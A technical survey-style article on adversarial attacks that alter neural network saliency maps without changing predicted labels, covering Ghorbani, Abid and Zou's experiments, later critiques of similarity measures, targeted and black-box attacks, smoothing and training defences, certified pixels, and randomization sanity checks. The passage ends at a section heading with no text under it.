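# "Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile": adversarial attacks on saliency explanations

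## The attack on saliency maps by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou

A saliency map is a set of scores meant to show how much each feature of an input mattered to a neural network's output. It is also called an attribution map or a feature-importance map. For a network that labels photographs, the features are pixels, and software usually draws the scores as a heat map over the picture. A doctor whose software labels a tissue slide "malignant" can look at the map to see which region counted towards the label.

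Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) write in *Rethinking Robustness* that researchers judge saliency maps by properties a good map should have, because they seldom know which pixels a network relied on. One such property is stability, which means that two nearly identical images with the same predicted label should have similar maps. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* that several widely used methods lack it. They called an explanation fragile when it changes substantially between two images that look the same to a person and get the same label from the network.

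### The explanation methods

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values, $x$, and computes a class score, $S_l(x)$, for each class $l$. It predicts the class with the highest score. The gradient of the class score, $\nabla_x S_l(x)$, contains the rate at which the score changes with each pixel while the others stay fixed.

The simple gradient method uses the sizes of these rates as the map. Ghorbani and colleagues also divided by their sum, so that the scores in any map add up to 1:

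$$R(x)_j = \frac{|\nabla_x S_l(x)_j|}{\sum_i |\nabla_x S_l(x)_i|}$$

Simple gradients have a known weakness, saturation. If a feature has already pushed the class score as high as it can, a further small change does nothing, and the feature gets a score near zero although it mattered a great deal. Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed integrated gradients in 2017 to deal with this. Their method starts from a reference input $x^0$, for instance an average image, and moves to the actual image in $M$ equal steps. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies by the difference between the two images:

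$$R(x) = \left| \frac{x - x^0}{M} \sum_{k=1}^{M} \nabla_x S_l\!\left(x^0 + \tfrac{k}{M}(x - x^0)\right) \right|$$

DeepLIFT, also from 2017, uses a reference input too, but works backwards through the network. It takes the change in the class score relative to the reference and divides it among the neurons in the layer below according to how much each of them changed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.

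Influence functions explain a prediction by training examples instead of pixels. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to neural networks in 2017. For a test example $z_t$ and a training example $z_i$, the influence is

$$I(z_i, z_t) = -\,g_t^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

Here $g_t$ lists how fast the loss (the network's error) on the test example changes with each trained weight, $g_i$ lists the same for the training example $z_i$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. $-H^{-1} g_i$ estimates how the weights would shift if $z_i$ counted for slightly more in training, and multiplying by $g_t$ gives the resulting change in the test loss. The training examples with the largest influence serve as the explanation.

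### Changing the explanation and keeping the label

Researchers had known since 2013 that a change too small to see can make a network mislabel an image. Such images are adversarial examples. A standard way to build one is to compute which direction of change in each pixel hurts the correct prediction, and to move every pixel a little in that direction. Ghorbani and colleagues kept this technique and gave it a different target. Their search looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

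$$\max_\delta \; \mathcal{D}\big(I(x_t),\, I(x_t+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad \text{label}(x_t+\delta) = \text{label}(x_t)$$

Here $I$ is the explanation and $\mathcal{D}$ measures how far two explanations differ. The first constraint says that no single pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, the perturbation size. For saliency maps the search runs as follows:

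1. Compute the map of the original image and choose a differentiable function $D$ that grows as the new map departs from it.
2. Find the gradient of $D$ with respect to the pixels, and move each pixel up or down by a fixed step according to the sign of that gradient.
3. Pull back any pixel that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value.
4. Repeat for a set number of rounds. Then discard every image along the way whose label has changed, and return the remaining one with the largest $D$.

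The choice of $D$ sets the goal of the attack. In the top-k attack, $D$ is minus the total score of the $k$ pixels that ranked highest in the original map. Since all scores add up to 1, any score these pixels lose must go to other pixels. The mass-centre attack treats the scores as weights and moves their centre of gravity as far as possible, on the reasoning that this centre often captures a viewer's attention. In a targeted version, $D$ is the total score inside a region that the attacker picks, so that the map highlights that region.

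Step 2 is difficult for most image networks because their neurons apply the ReLU function, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. This makes the network piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each linear region. A tiny change to the pixels therefore leaves the simple gradient map unchanged. The map's own derivative is zero, and there is no direction for the search to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, a smooth curve close to ReLU, while they computed the direction. The resulting images also altered the maps of the original ReLU network. The method assumes the attacker has the network's weights.

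The unchanged label is a condition of the search, since step 4 discards any image whose label changes, though summaries of the paper often present it as a result. The experiment showed that saliency maps can still change substantially under this condition, and the paper's analysis of second derivatives offers a reason why.

### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The main test used SqueezeNet, a small pre-trained classifier, and 512 images it classified correctly from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each attack ran for 300 rounds with a step of 0.5. Ghorbani and colleagues repeated the work on CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images, with a network of their own that reached 73% accuracy. As a baseline, they added random noise that moved each pixel up or down by exactly $\epsilon$ with equal probability.

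Ghorbani, Abid and Zou compared the maps before and after the attack in two ways. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scored pixels that remain in the top $k$. Spearman's rank correlation compares the orderings of all pixels and gives 1 for identical orderings and 0 for no correlation.

Most of the headline figures are for $\epsilon = 8$, but the paper does not state the scale. It must be the usual 0 to 255 for pixel brightness, which makes 8 about 3% of the full range. On a scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 8 would have no effect, and the first step of 0.5 would already move a pixel halfway from black to white. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) reran the attacks in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* and write the bound for two of their datasets as 8/255.

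At that size, random noise alone left less than 30% overlap in the top 1,000 pixels, on average, for all three saliency methods. SqueezeNet takes images of 227 × 227 pixels, so two unrelated maps would share about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels by chance. The noisy maps were therefore still clearly related to the originals, but most of the top pixels had changed. The attacks changed the maps much more than noise did, and significantly so even at $\epsilon = 2$. The top-k and mass-centre attacks had about the same effect on overlap and rank correlation, but the mass-centre attack moved the centre of the map further. In the three ImageNet examples that open the paper, the network's confidence in its label rose after the attack.

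Integrated gradients was the most robust of the three methods to both noise and attacks. This ranking did not hold on ResNet50, a larger classifier, where Kamath and colleagues measured a top-k overlap under random noise of 0.38 for simple gradients and 0.26 for integrated gradients. CIFAR-10 images were more resistant than ImageNet images, which Ghorbani and colleagues link to CIFAR-10 images having fewer pixels.

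### Roses and sunflowers

For influence functions, the team followed the set-up of Koh and Liang. They took InceptionNet v3, another pre-trained image network, froze everything except its last layer, and trained that layer on 1,000 pictures to tell roses from sunflowers. The network reached 97.5% accuracy on held-out pictures. Because they trained only the last layer, they could compute influences exactly for its weights and then trace the effect back to the pixels of the test image.

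This attack needs a single step. It computes how the influence of the three most influential training images depends on each test pixel, and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers their combined influence:

$$\delta = -\epsilon \,\text{sign}\Big(\nabla_{x_t} \sum_{i=1}^{3} I(z_{(i)}, z_t)\Big)$$

Across 200 test images attacked at $\epsilon = 8$, an average of 2 of the 5 most influential training images stayed in the top 5, and the influences before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. In one case, the network correctly labelled a sunflower, and the most influential training images showed sunflowers and yellow petals. After the attack, the network was even more confident in that label, but the most influential images showed pink and red roses. In another case, the order of influence almost reversed.

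Here, random noise lowered the rank correlation only to about 0.8 at $\epsilon \approx 10$ and mostly left the top images in place. At the highest noise level, confidence in the label changed on average by less than 1% under random noise and less than 5% under the attack. The evidence is narrower than for saliency maps, since it comes from one two-class problem and one trainable layer.

### The dispute over top-k overlap

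The random-noise result depends more than the others on how similarity is measured. If every bright spot in a map moved one pixel to the left, a viewer would see the same map, but top-k overlap could fall a long way. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge something close to this in an appendix, where they write that random noise "did not substantially change the global shape of the saliency maps", although local pockets were sensitive. They also found that the movement of the map's centre matched their own impression of change better than overlap or rank correlation did.

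Kamath and colleagues built their case on this point. In their view top-k overlap "overpenalizes" small local shifts, to the degree that random noise can pass for a strong attack. They proposed counting a pixel as kept if it lies close to an old one. With $S_k$ for the top pixels before the change, $T_k$ for those after it, and $N_w(S_k)$ for all positions within $w$ pixels of the old ones in either direction, their score is

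$$\frac{|N_w(S_k) \cap T_k|}{k}$$

With $w = 0$ this is ordinary top-k overlap. With $w = 3$, each old pixel stands for a window of 7 × 7. Random noise on ImageNet images and an ordinary ResNet50 gave these averages (LRP, layer-wise relevance propagation, is the older method from which DeepLIFT grew):

| Method | Top-k overlap | Counting pixels within 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 0.38 | 0.79 |
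| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| LRP | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Part of this large jump comes from the size of the windows. A thousand 7 × 7 windows contain 49,000 pixels if none overlap, and the whole image has 51,529. If the original thousand pixels were scattered at random, their windows would cover about 61% of the image, and an unrelated map would score around 0.6. Real top pixels cluster, which lowers this baseline, and the low figure for LRP suggests that it can fall a good deal. The table includes no baseline, so readers cannot tell how much of the 0.79 reflects real stability.

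The problem is worse for small images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, Kamath and colleagues report that the top-k attack leaves an overlap near 40%, which rises above 90% when immediate neighbours also count. They used $k = 100$, and a hundred 3 × 3 windows add up to 900 pixels, more than the 784 in the whole image.

Their evidence from human viewers is suggestive at most. They showed people pictures of flowers with two maps, one for the original image and one for a perturbed copy, without saying which was which. About 70% of the answers were counted as agreeing with the new measure and 30% as agreeing with top-k overlap. However, the first group included answers that the two maps were different but both relatable to the image, so a viewer who noticed that the map had changed could still be counted as supporting the measure that shows little change.

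The original claim about random noise now holds only for individual pixels, and it varies with the data. On the same flower pictures, integrated gradients kept 82% of the top 1,000 pixels under random noise, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The claim about deliberate attacks holds up better. For one flower image that Kamath and colleagues display, top-k overlap after the attack was 0.14, and allowing for immediate neighbours raised it only to between 0.25 and 0.37, depending on which map supplies the windows. Most of its top pixels had therefore moved by more than one position. One-pixel shifts also barely affect the measured movement of the map's centre, and by that measure too the mass-centre attack had a far larger effect than noise. The attack was weaker when Kamath and colleagues aimed it at their own measure, but this does not prove that the maps are safe, and they concluded that such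 attacks may need different ideas.

Kiourti and colleagues raised a different objection in December 2025. Two images with the same label may still have quite different class scores, and then the network itself treats them differently, so a change in the map may be no fault of the saliency method. They would call two images similar only if the images are close and the scores for the predicted class are too:

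$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta, \qquad \|\tilde x - x\|_2 \le \rho$$

where $F_y$ is the class score and $\delta$ and $\rho$ are fixed limits. For each test image they trained a small generative network to produce such neighbours, and averaged the distance between the maps. Their measure put the saliency methods in the same order for well-trained and badly trained networks (83.9% and 56.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10), whereas an older sensitivity measure changed the order.

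The principle seems right, and the label condition in the original attack is looser than it could be, but Kiourti and colleagues apply their definition less strictly than they state it. They deliberately chose a large $\delta$, and the neighbours they display may differ by up to 5 in class score. If the other scores stay fixed, a difference of 5 changes the odds of the class by a factor of almost 150. Their formula also compares raw scores, so a method that produces large numbers can look unstable whatever its maps look like.

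No replacement is generally accepted. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) still reports top-k overlap, along with a rank correlation and the angle between the two maps. *FRInGe* (2026), which presents a variant of integrated gradients, drops rankings. It scales each map to the same overall size, then adds ten samples of small random noise to the image and records the largest change in the map relative to the size of the noise. This solves the problem with raw scores, but it still compares maps pixel by pixel, so a bright spot that shifts sideways still counts as a change.

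### A changed map and a broken method

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou softened their wording between versions. The 2017 abstract and the workshop version both called the interpretation of deep learning predictions "extremely fragile". The 2017 abstract also stressed that even small random perturbations can change feature importance, and suggested that fragility could be a fundamental challenge. The abstract of Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019), published at AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, no longer includes the phrase "extremely fragile" or mentions random perturbations. It refers to "systematic perturbations" and calls robustness "a general challenge". The title did not change. Given what the appendix reports about random noise, the later abstract is more accurate.

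The 2017 text was also slightly inconsistent. Ghorbani and colleagues called the maps of the perturbed images "meaningless" in the caption of the first figure, but in the conclusion they denied that interpretations are meaningless and asked only for caution in using them. In the published version they went further and stated that the attack does not show that the saliency methods are "broken".

For simple gradients this follows from the definition. The map of the altered image correctly shows how fast the class score changes with each pixel at that image, which anyone can check by slightly changing a high-scoring pixel and watching the score. The map of the original image is just as correct about the original. The two maps differ because the network's sensitivity differs between the two images, which are only a few brightness levels apart. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient-based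 methods, reports that later research reached the same diagnosis, tracing manipulated maps to the network's uneven decision boundaries rather than to the methods that draw the maps.

The attack undermines an inference that readers make from the map. A doctor who sees part of a slide highlighted will tend to conclude that the network classified the slide as malignant because of that tissue, and may look for similar tissue in other patients. Even a correct map of local sensitivity does not support that conclusion if the map for an indistinguishable slide with the same label highlights a different area. Ghorbani and colleagues add that someone could exploit this to misdirect the doctor, and that the tampering might be especially hard to detect because the label stays the same.

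## Why a small change to the image moves the map, and how to limit it

For an image with only two pixels, a small ReLU network can compute the score $S(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$ as $x_2+\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. At the image (1.00, 0.99), the score is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the simple gradient map gives all the importance to the first pixel. Changing each pixel by 0.01, to (0.99, 1.00), leaves the score at 1.00 but changes the gradient to (0, 1), which moves all the importance to the second pixel. Both maps are locally correct, because a tiny change to $x_2$ has no effect on the score at the first image, and a tiny change to $x_1$ has no effect at the second.

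*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of explanation methods, traces the attacks on ReLU networks to the borders between the networks' linear regions. The score is continuous across a border, but the gradient jumps. A small change that moves an image across a border can therefore alter its saliency map sharply while barely changing its score.

### Why more pixels make it worse

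Ghorbani and colleagues explained the effect with the Hessian, $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the score. It records how fast the gradient at each pixel changes when any pixel changes. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$\nabla_x S(x+\delta)-\nabla_x S(x)\approx H\delta$$

In a linear model, $H$ is zero and the map never changes. In a ReLU network, $H$ is also zero inside each linear region, so the formula describes the softplus version of the network, which the attack uses to choose the direction of the perturbation.

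The simplest model with a changing gradient is $S=g(w^\top x)$, a single set of weights $w$ followed by a curved function $g$. The relative change in each pixel's gradient is then

$$\frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}\;w^\top\delta$$

An attacker who may change each pixel by $\epsilon$ maximizes $w^\top\delta$ by moving every pixel in the direction of its weight's sign, which gives $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. If $w$ has length 1 and all $d$ weights are equal, this is $\epsilon\sqrt d$. The factor $\sqrt d$ is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, and 388 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Random changes of $\pm\epsilon$ mostly cancel, so their typical effect on $w^\top\delta$ is only $\epsilon$, whatever the dimension. This fits the findings that attacks did far more damage than noise and that CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack.

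Part of the growth comes from limiting the change to each value rather than to the image as a whole. If each of $d$ values may move by $\epsilon$, the whole image may move a straight-line distance of up to $\epsilon\sqrt d$. Fixing a limit on that distance instead removes the factor of $\sqrt d$ in this model.

A more serious limit of the model is that it cannot reproduce the attack. Its gradient is $g'(w^\top x)\,w$, so a perturbation multiplies every pixel's score by the same factor and the normalised map stays the same. For the map to change shape, the network needs at least two hidden units with different weights, so that their relative contributions to the gradient can change. For positive pixel values, the max example has two such units, $\text{ReLU}(x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, and crossing the border switches the second one off.

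In the one-layer model, the direction that changes the gradient most is also the one that changes the prediction most. Ghorbani and colleagues show that this fails in a two-layer model whose hidden units have weight vectors at right angles to each other. There, the map changes fastest along one unit's weight vector, while the score changes fastest along a mixture of all of them. They also measured the angle between the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and describe them as orthogonal. In thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to a right angle, so the measurement suggests that the map's sensitivity has little to do with the prediction's. An attacker can then change the map a lot without changing the label.

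### Attacks with more control or less knowledge

The original attack pushed the map away from its starting point or into a chosen region. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, reproduced a complete map of the attacker's choice. In one example the new map displays a sentence announcing that someone has manipulated the explanation. In another, a picture of a dog receives the map of a cat. With $h$ for the explanation, $h^t$ for the target map and $g$ for the network's output, they used gradient descent to minimise

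$$\|h(x_{adv})-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x_{adv})-g(x)\|^2$$

The first term moves the map towards the target, the second keeps the output close to its original value, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. The formula does not limit how much the image changes. The search starts from the original image and takes small steps, and Dombrowski and colleagues checked afterwards that the two images looked alike.

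They tested six methods: simple gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, LRP, and two variants of backpropagation called guided backpropagation and pattern attribution. For each method, they attacked 100 ImageNet images on VGG-16, a standard image classifier, using the map of another random image as the target. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets. No label changed, and the median change in the output was on the order of 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results. These small output changes weaken, but do not remove, the objection of Kiourti and colleagues that two images with the same label may have quite different scores. The outputs here are probabilities, and a raw class score can change noticeably while a probability near 1 hardly changes.

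Both attacks need the network's weights. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, need only its predictions and its maps, along with a stock of other images. Their attack has three steps:

1. Find the class that the network ranks second for the image, and choose the stock image that the network assigns to that class with most confidence.
2. Compute the map of this second image and keep the colour values with the highest positive scores.
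3. Blend those values faintly into the original image at the same positions.

They measured the total change in the map as a percentage of the original map's total. They used a version of DeepLIFT that averages over several reference inputs, and blended in the top 10% of positive values at a strength of 3%. On ViT-B16, a vision transformer, this changed the map by 72%, compared with 32% for random noise, and changed the network's confidence by about 1 percentage point. On ResNet-18, an older type of network, the attack changed the map by 38% and noise changed it by 35%. When they used only the top 1% of values, noise changed the ResNet-18 map more than the attack did. The evidence that maps are vulnerable to an outsider is therefore good for the transformer but weak for ResNet-18. An outsider also cannot choose what the new map looks like, as Dombrowski and colleagues could.

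### The curvature bound

All images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it, just as the steepest way up a hill is perpendicular to a contour line. Moving along the surface leaves the score unchanged, but the gradient changes direction wherever the surface bends. In the max example, the contour for a score of 1.00 has a right-angled corner at (1, 1), and the two images lie on either side of that corner.

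Dombrowski and colleagues turned this picture into a bound. Let $h$ be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let $p$ and $p_0$ be two nearby images on the same connected piece of surface. For a softplus network whose gradient never falls below some minimum length there,

$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\|\;\le\;|\lambda_{max}|\,d_g(p,p_0)\;\le\;\beta\,C\,d_g(p,p_0)$$

Here $\lambda_{max}$ is the greatest curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood, $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface, and $C$ depends on the weights and the minimum gradient length. The first inequality holds because the gradient turns by at most $\lambda_{max}$ per unit length of the path.

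The second inequality comes from the shape of softplus. Its slope rises from 0 to 1 over an interval whose width is proportional to $1/\beta$, and its second derivative never exceeds $\beta/4$. The proof applies this limit layer by layer to bound the Hessian, then divides by the minimum gradient length to bound the curvature. A smaller $\beta$ spreads each kink over a wider interval, so the surface bends more gently.

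Distance along the surface can also be much longer than the straight line between two images. Even in the max example, the path around the corner is 0.02 long, while the straight line is about 0.014. Two images that look identical may therefore be far apart along the surface, and the bound depends on that distance.

For a ReLU network, $\beta$ is infinite, so the bound gives no limit. For a deep softplus network, $C$ contains products of the weight norms of all layers, so the bound is probably far too loose to certify any particular map. In practice, the bound shows which setting to change.

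### Smoothing the explanation

Dombrowski and colleagues proposed computing the map from a copy of the network in which softplus with a small $\beta$ replaces ReLU. The original network still makes the prediction. In the max example, the first pixel's share of the map becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(x_1-x_2)}}$$

With $\beta=1$, the change from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) lowers this share only from 0.5025 to 0.4975. With $\beta=100$, the share still falls from 0.73 to 0.27.

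On VGG-16, a $\beta$ of around 1 worked well. Lowering $\beta$ recovered the original map from manipulated images for all six methods. Dombrowski and colleagues also tested an attack that targets the smoothed map directly, which is possible if the attacker knows about the smoothing. The resulting maps matched their targets less well, and the changes to the images were about as visible as before or slightly more visible. Smoothing makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. SmoothGrad, an older technique that averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, gave similar protection but needs 10 to 50 times the computation. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a one-layer network, the two techniques give the same map in the limit of infinitely many copies.

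However, the smoothed map explains a different function from the deployed network. In the example, the smoothed score is 1.69 at both images, while the real score is 1.00. At (1.00, 0.99) the map gives the second pixel almost half the importance, although a tiny change to that pixel has no effect on the real score. A reader may still prefer this map, since after a change of just over 0.01 the second pixel determines the score instead. But the map describes behaviour around the image, so it will mislead anyone who reads it as the network's sensitivity at the image. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, call the resulting distortion an "explanation gap" and propose a way to measure it. They point out that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels, a kind of detail that smoothing removes.

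Smoothing a trained network's activations can greatly change its predictions. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) replaced the activation in a trained ResNet50 with a smooth one and tested the network on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The maps became almost perfectly stable, but accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, which is chance level. A deployed network would keep its accuracy if the smoothed copy were used only to compute the maps, but the maps would then explain a copy that performs at chance.

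### Training networks with steadier maps

The alternative is to train a network whose surface bends less, so the map and the prediction come from the same function. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour argue that a larger learning rate, the size of the steps in training, is enough to do this. Training with large steps cannot settle in sharp valleys of the loss, so it ends in flatter regions. Under several assumptions, including that training has nearly converged, they prove that flatness with respect to the weights leads, on average, to lower curvature with respect to the image.

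To test this, they searched for the small perturbation that changes the map most, with a penalty for changing the output. Their sensitivity score is the distance between the maps before and after the perturbation, each scaled to length 1, minus the penalty. Lower scores are better, and the maximum is about 2.

| Training | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
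|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Training on attacked images | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |

If the penalty is negligible, 0.61 corresponds to a turn of about 36 degrees and 0.10 to about 6. Training with the gradient penalty worked equally well but took about four times as long. These are good results against an attacker who knows the weights, but they come from one search procedure, tested on networks trained from scratch on a small dataset. The theorem compares learning rates and does not limit the change in any single map, so a better search could find larger changes.

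The benefit often fails to carry over to attention maps, which many people use to explain transformers. A transformer divides an image into patches, and its attention weights determine how much each patch contributes to the next layer. The softmax operation makes these weights add up to 1. Mehrpanah and colleagues show that the more concentrated the weights can become, the more the map can change, because concentrated weight can move from one patch to another. A larger learning rate allows more concentration and can therefore make attention maps more fragile. Removing the softmax normalisation restored the benefit with some activation functions, but it prevents the use of existing pre-trained weights. A stable map can also be uninformative. An attention map that gives every patch the same weight is as stable as possible but doesn't single out any part of the image.

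Adversarial training (training on attacked images) has mixed effects on maps. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that it concentrated the maps on fewer pixels and made them steadier under random noise. They also measured how much a map changes relative to the change in the class scores, where lower is better. For simple gradients on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, adversarial training raised this measure from 11.0 to 13.1. Blurring the activations in an early layer during training lowered it to 11.8, but on CIFAR-10 the blur barely helped (2.55 to 2.54, against 2.33 for ordinary training). In all six combinations of dataset and method, the network trained with the blur still did worse on this measure than the ordinary one. Accuracy on Imagenette fell from 96% to 71% with adversarial training and to 67% with the blur.

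Bhusal and colleagues tested the maps with noise, so their results don't show whether the maps would withstand a deliberate attack. In a study, 65 people rated the blurred network's maps as more sufficient and trustworthy. This is evidence that the maps look convincing, but a wrong map can look convincing too.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, warn that a very stable map can still point to a misleading region. They therefore train the network to classify images correctly, keep its output and map steady when someone attacks the image, and produce maps that match a guide. They apply the same conditions to blends of two training images. The maps come from Grad-CAM, which highlights broad areas by weighting the activations of a late layer.

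The attacker in this training tries to change the label, not the map. Accuracy under that attack on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, rose from 39% with ordinary training to 98%. The evidence on maps is less clear. Chen and colleagues gave the network only the highlighted area and measured how far its confidence fell. On Caltech101, confidence fell 1.4 points, compared with 38.7 after ordinary training. On photographs from one wildlife camera, it fell 65.5 points, compared with 38.4, so the highlighted area in those photographs contained less of what the prediction depended on.

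The choice of guide may be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues used a greyscale copy of each image to avoid paying people to mark the relevant regions, but this copy gives high values to anything bright, including a bright background. Their theoretical guarantee concerns average error and assumes a limit on how fast the map can change, which the attacks call into doubt.

### Certified pixels

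Only certification gives a guarantee for a particular image against every attacker, including one who knows the weights. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels. They reduce a map to two labels, "important" for the top $K$ per cent of pixels and "unimportant" for the rest. They then add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma=0.15$ to 100 copies of the image and compute the map of each. A pixel receives a label if it would have that label in more than a share $\tau=0.75$ of all noisy copies, which the sample must establish with 99.9% confidence. Otherwise the method abstains. A theorem about randomized smoothing then guarantees that no perturbation shorter than

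$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\approx 0.10$$

can change the label, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and length means straight-line distance over all colour values.

This radius is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, an attacker who stays within it can change about 650 of the 150,528 colour values, each by one brightness level. The attack of Ghorbani and colleagues at $\epsilon=8$ can move an image of that size by up to about 12, roughly 120 times the certified radius. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed two-label map, not the scores that the original method produces.

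Anani and colleagues tested 12 explanation methods on five networks, with 100 ImageNet images. Even at this radius, simple gradients and integrated gradients had almost no certified pixels when computed at the input, although integrated gradients had shown an advantage in the original experiments. LRP and RISE did best. RISE hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the output. LRP had been the least stable method in the noise test by Kamath and colleagues. Neither ranking is likely to hold in general, because LRP is a family of rules and the two tests used different networks and measures.

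Anani and colleagues also checked whether certified pixels were in the right place. They joined four images of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid and counted how many of the pixels certified as important for one class fell inside that class's image. RISE and LRP did well. Simple gradients computed at the last spatial layer of ResNet-18 had one of the highest certification rates but located the right image no better than chance. Their maps at that layer showed almost the same grid pattern for every picture.

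## Tests that change the network instead of the image

A saliency map can also be stable because it depends little on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two randomization tests for this defect, both of which keep the image fixed and replace the network. One compares the map from a trained network with the map from a network of the same design with random weights. The other compares the maps from a network trained on correct labels and one trained on shuffled labels. If the two maps look alike, the method isn't showing what the network learned, so it can't help explain why the network makes mistakes.

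### Random weights and shuffled labels

For the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the output layer's weights with random numbers and recomputed the maps. They then did the same to each layer below in turn, until no learned weights remained. In a variant, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact. The largest network was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, which they randomized in 17 blocks. The others were a small convolutional network and a plain fully connected one, each trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST.

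Adebayo and colleagues ran the label test only on the small networks. After shuffling the training labels, they trained each network until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of its training images. A network can do this only by memorising the images, and its accuracy on new images stays at chance. They argue, for example, that if diagnoses were assigned to CT scans at random and the explanations did not change, the explanations would have nothing to do with how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

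Simple gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, since their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero as it works back through each ReLU. Its maps stayed almost the same however many layers had random weights. So did the maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. In the label test, the guided backpropagation maps changed but still covered most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have accepted them.

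The result for integrated gradients depended on how the maps were compared. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of Inception v3, the map for a picture of a bird still showed a recognisable bird. The rank correlation between the original and new maps also stayed high when it used absolute scores, but with the signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the randomization began.

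### The signs of integrated gradients

This split result grew out of an earlier dispute. The workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations, both visually and quantitatively. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three inventors of integrated gradients, traced the result for their method to two choices in the analysis.

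One was to count black pixels. Because integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between the image and the reference, a black reference gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, whatever the network. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST picture is black, and all these ties push the rank correlation up. If a share $p$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining absolute scores are unrelated, the correlation for a large image is

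$$\rho=\frac{3p}{3p+(1-p)^2}$$

With $p=0.8$, this is 0.98. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the trained and randomized networks dropped to about 0.4.

The remaining 0.4 came from ignoring signs. If the gradient is random, each score is the pixel's brightness times a random number, so bright pixels tend to have large absolute scores in both maps. In a simulation, this effect alone gave a correlation of 0.42. With the signs restored, the correlation went to zero even with the black pixels included.

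So the scores do depend on the network, but the usual heat map hides this. It plots absolute values, which show the outline of the object whether or not the network has learned anything. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative scores separately, and agree that how such maps are displayed needs more work.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, removed the multiplication by the image. On Inception v3, the maps then looked random from the third randomized layer onwards, and their similarity to the original map was about half what it was with the multiplication. On text, the method's scores changed when the weights were randomized, with or without the multiplication. For this test they used BERT, a language model they had trained to classify sentences as positive or negative. BERT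 represents each word by a long list of numbers, and the word's score is the sum over that list. Positive and negative values cancel in the sum, so the scores don't retain an outline of the input.

In a linear model, multiplying a pixel's weight by its brightness gives exactly what the pixel adds to the score, so the multiplication isn't a mistake in itself. But readers should expect a map made this way from a photograph to show the object, so seeing the object there isn't evidence that the network recognised it.

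### Why a random network finds edges

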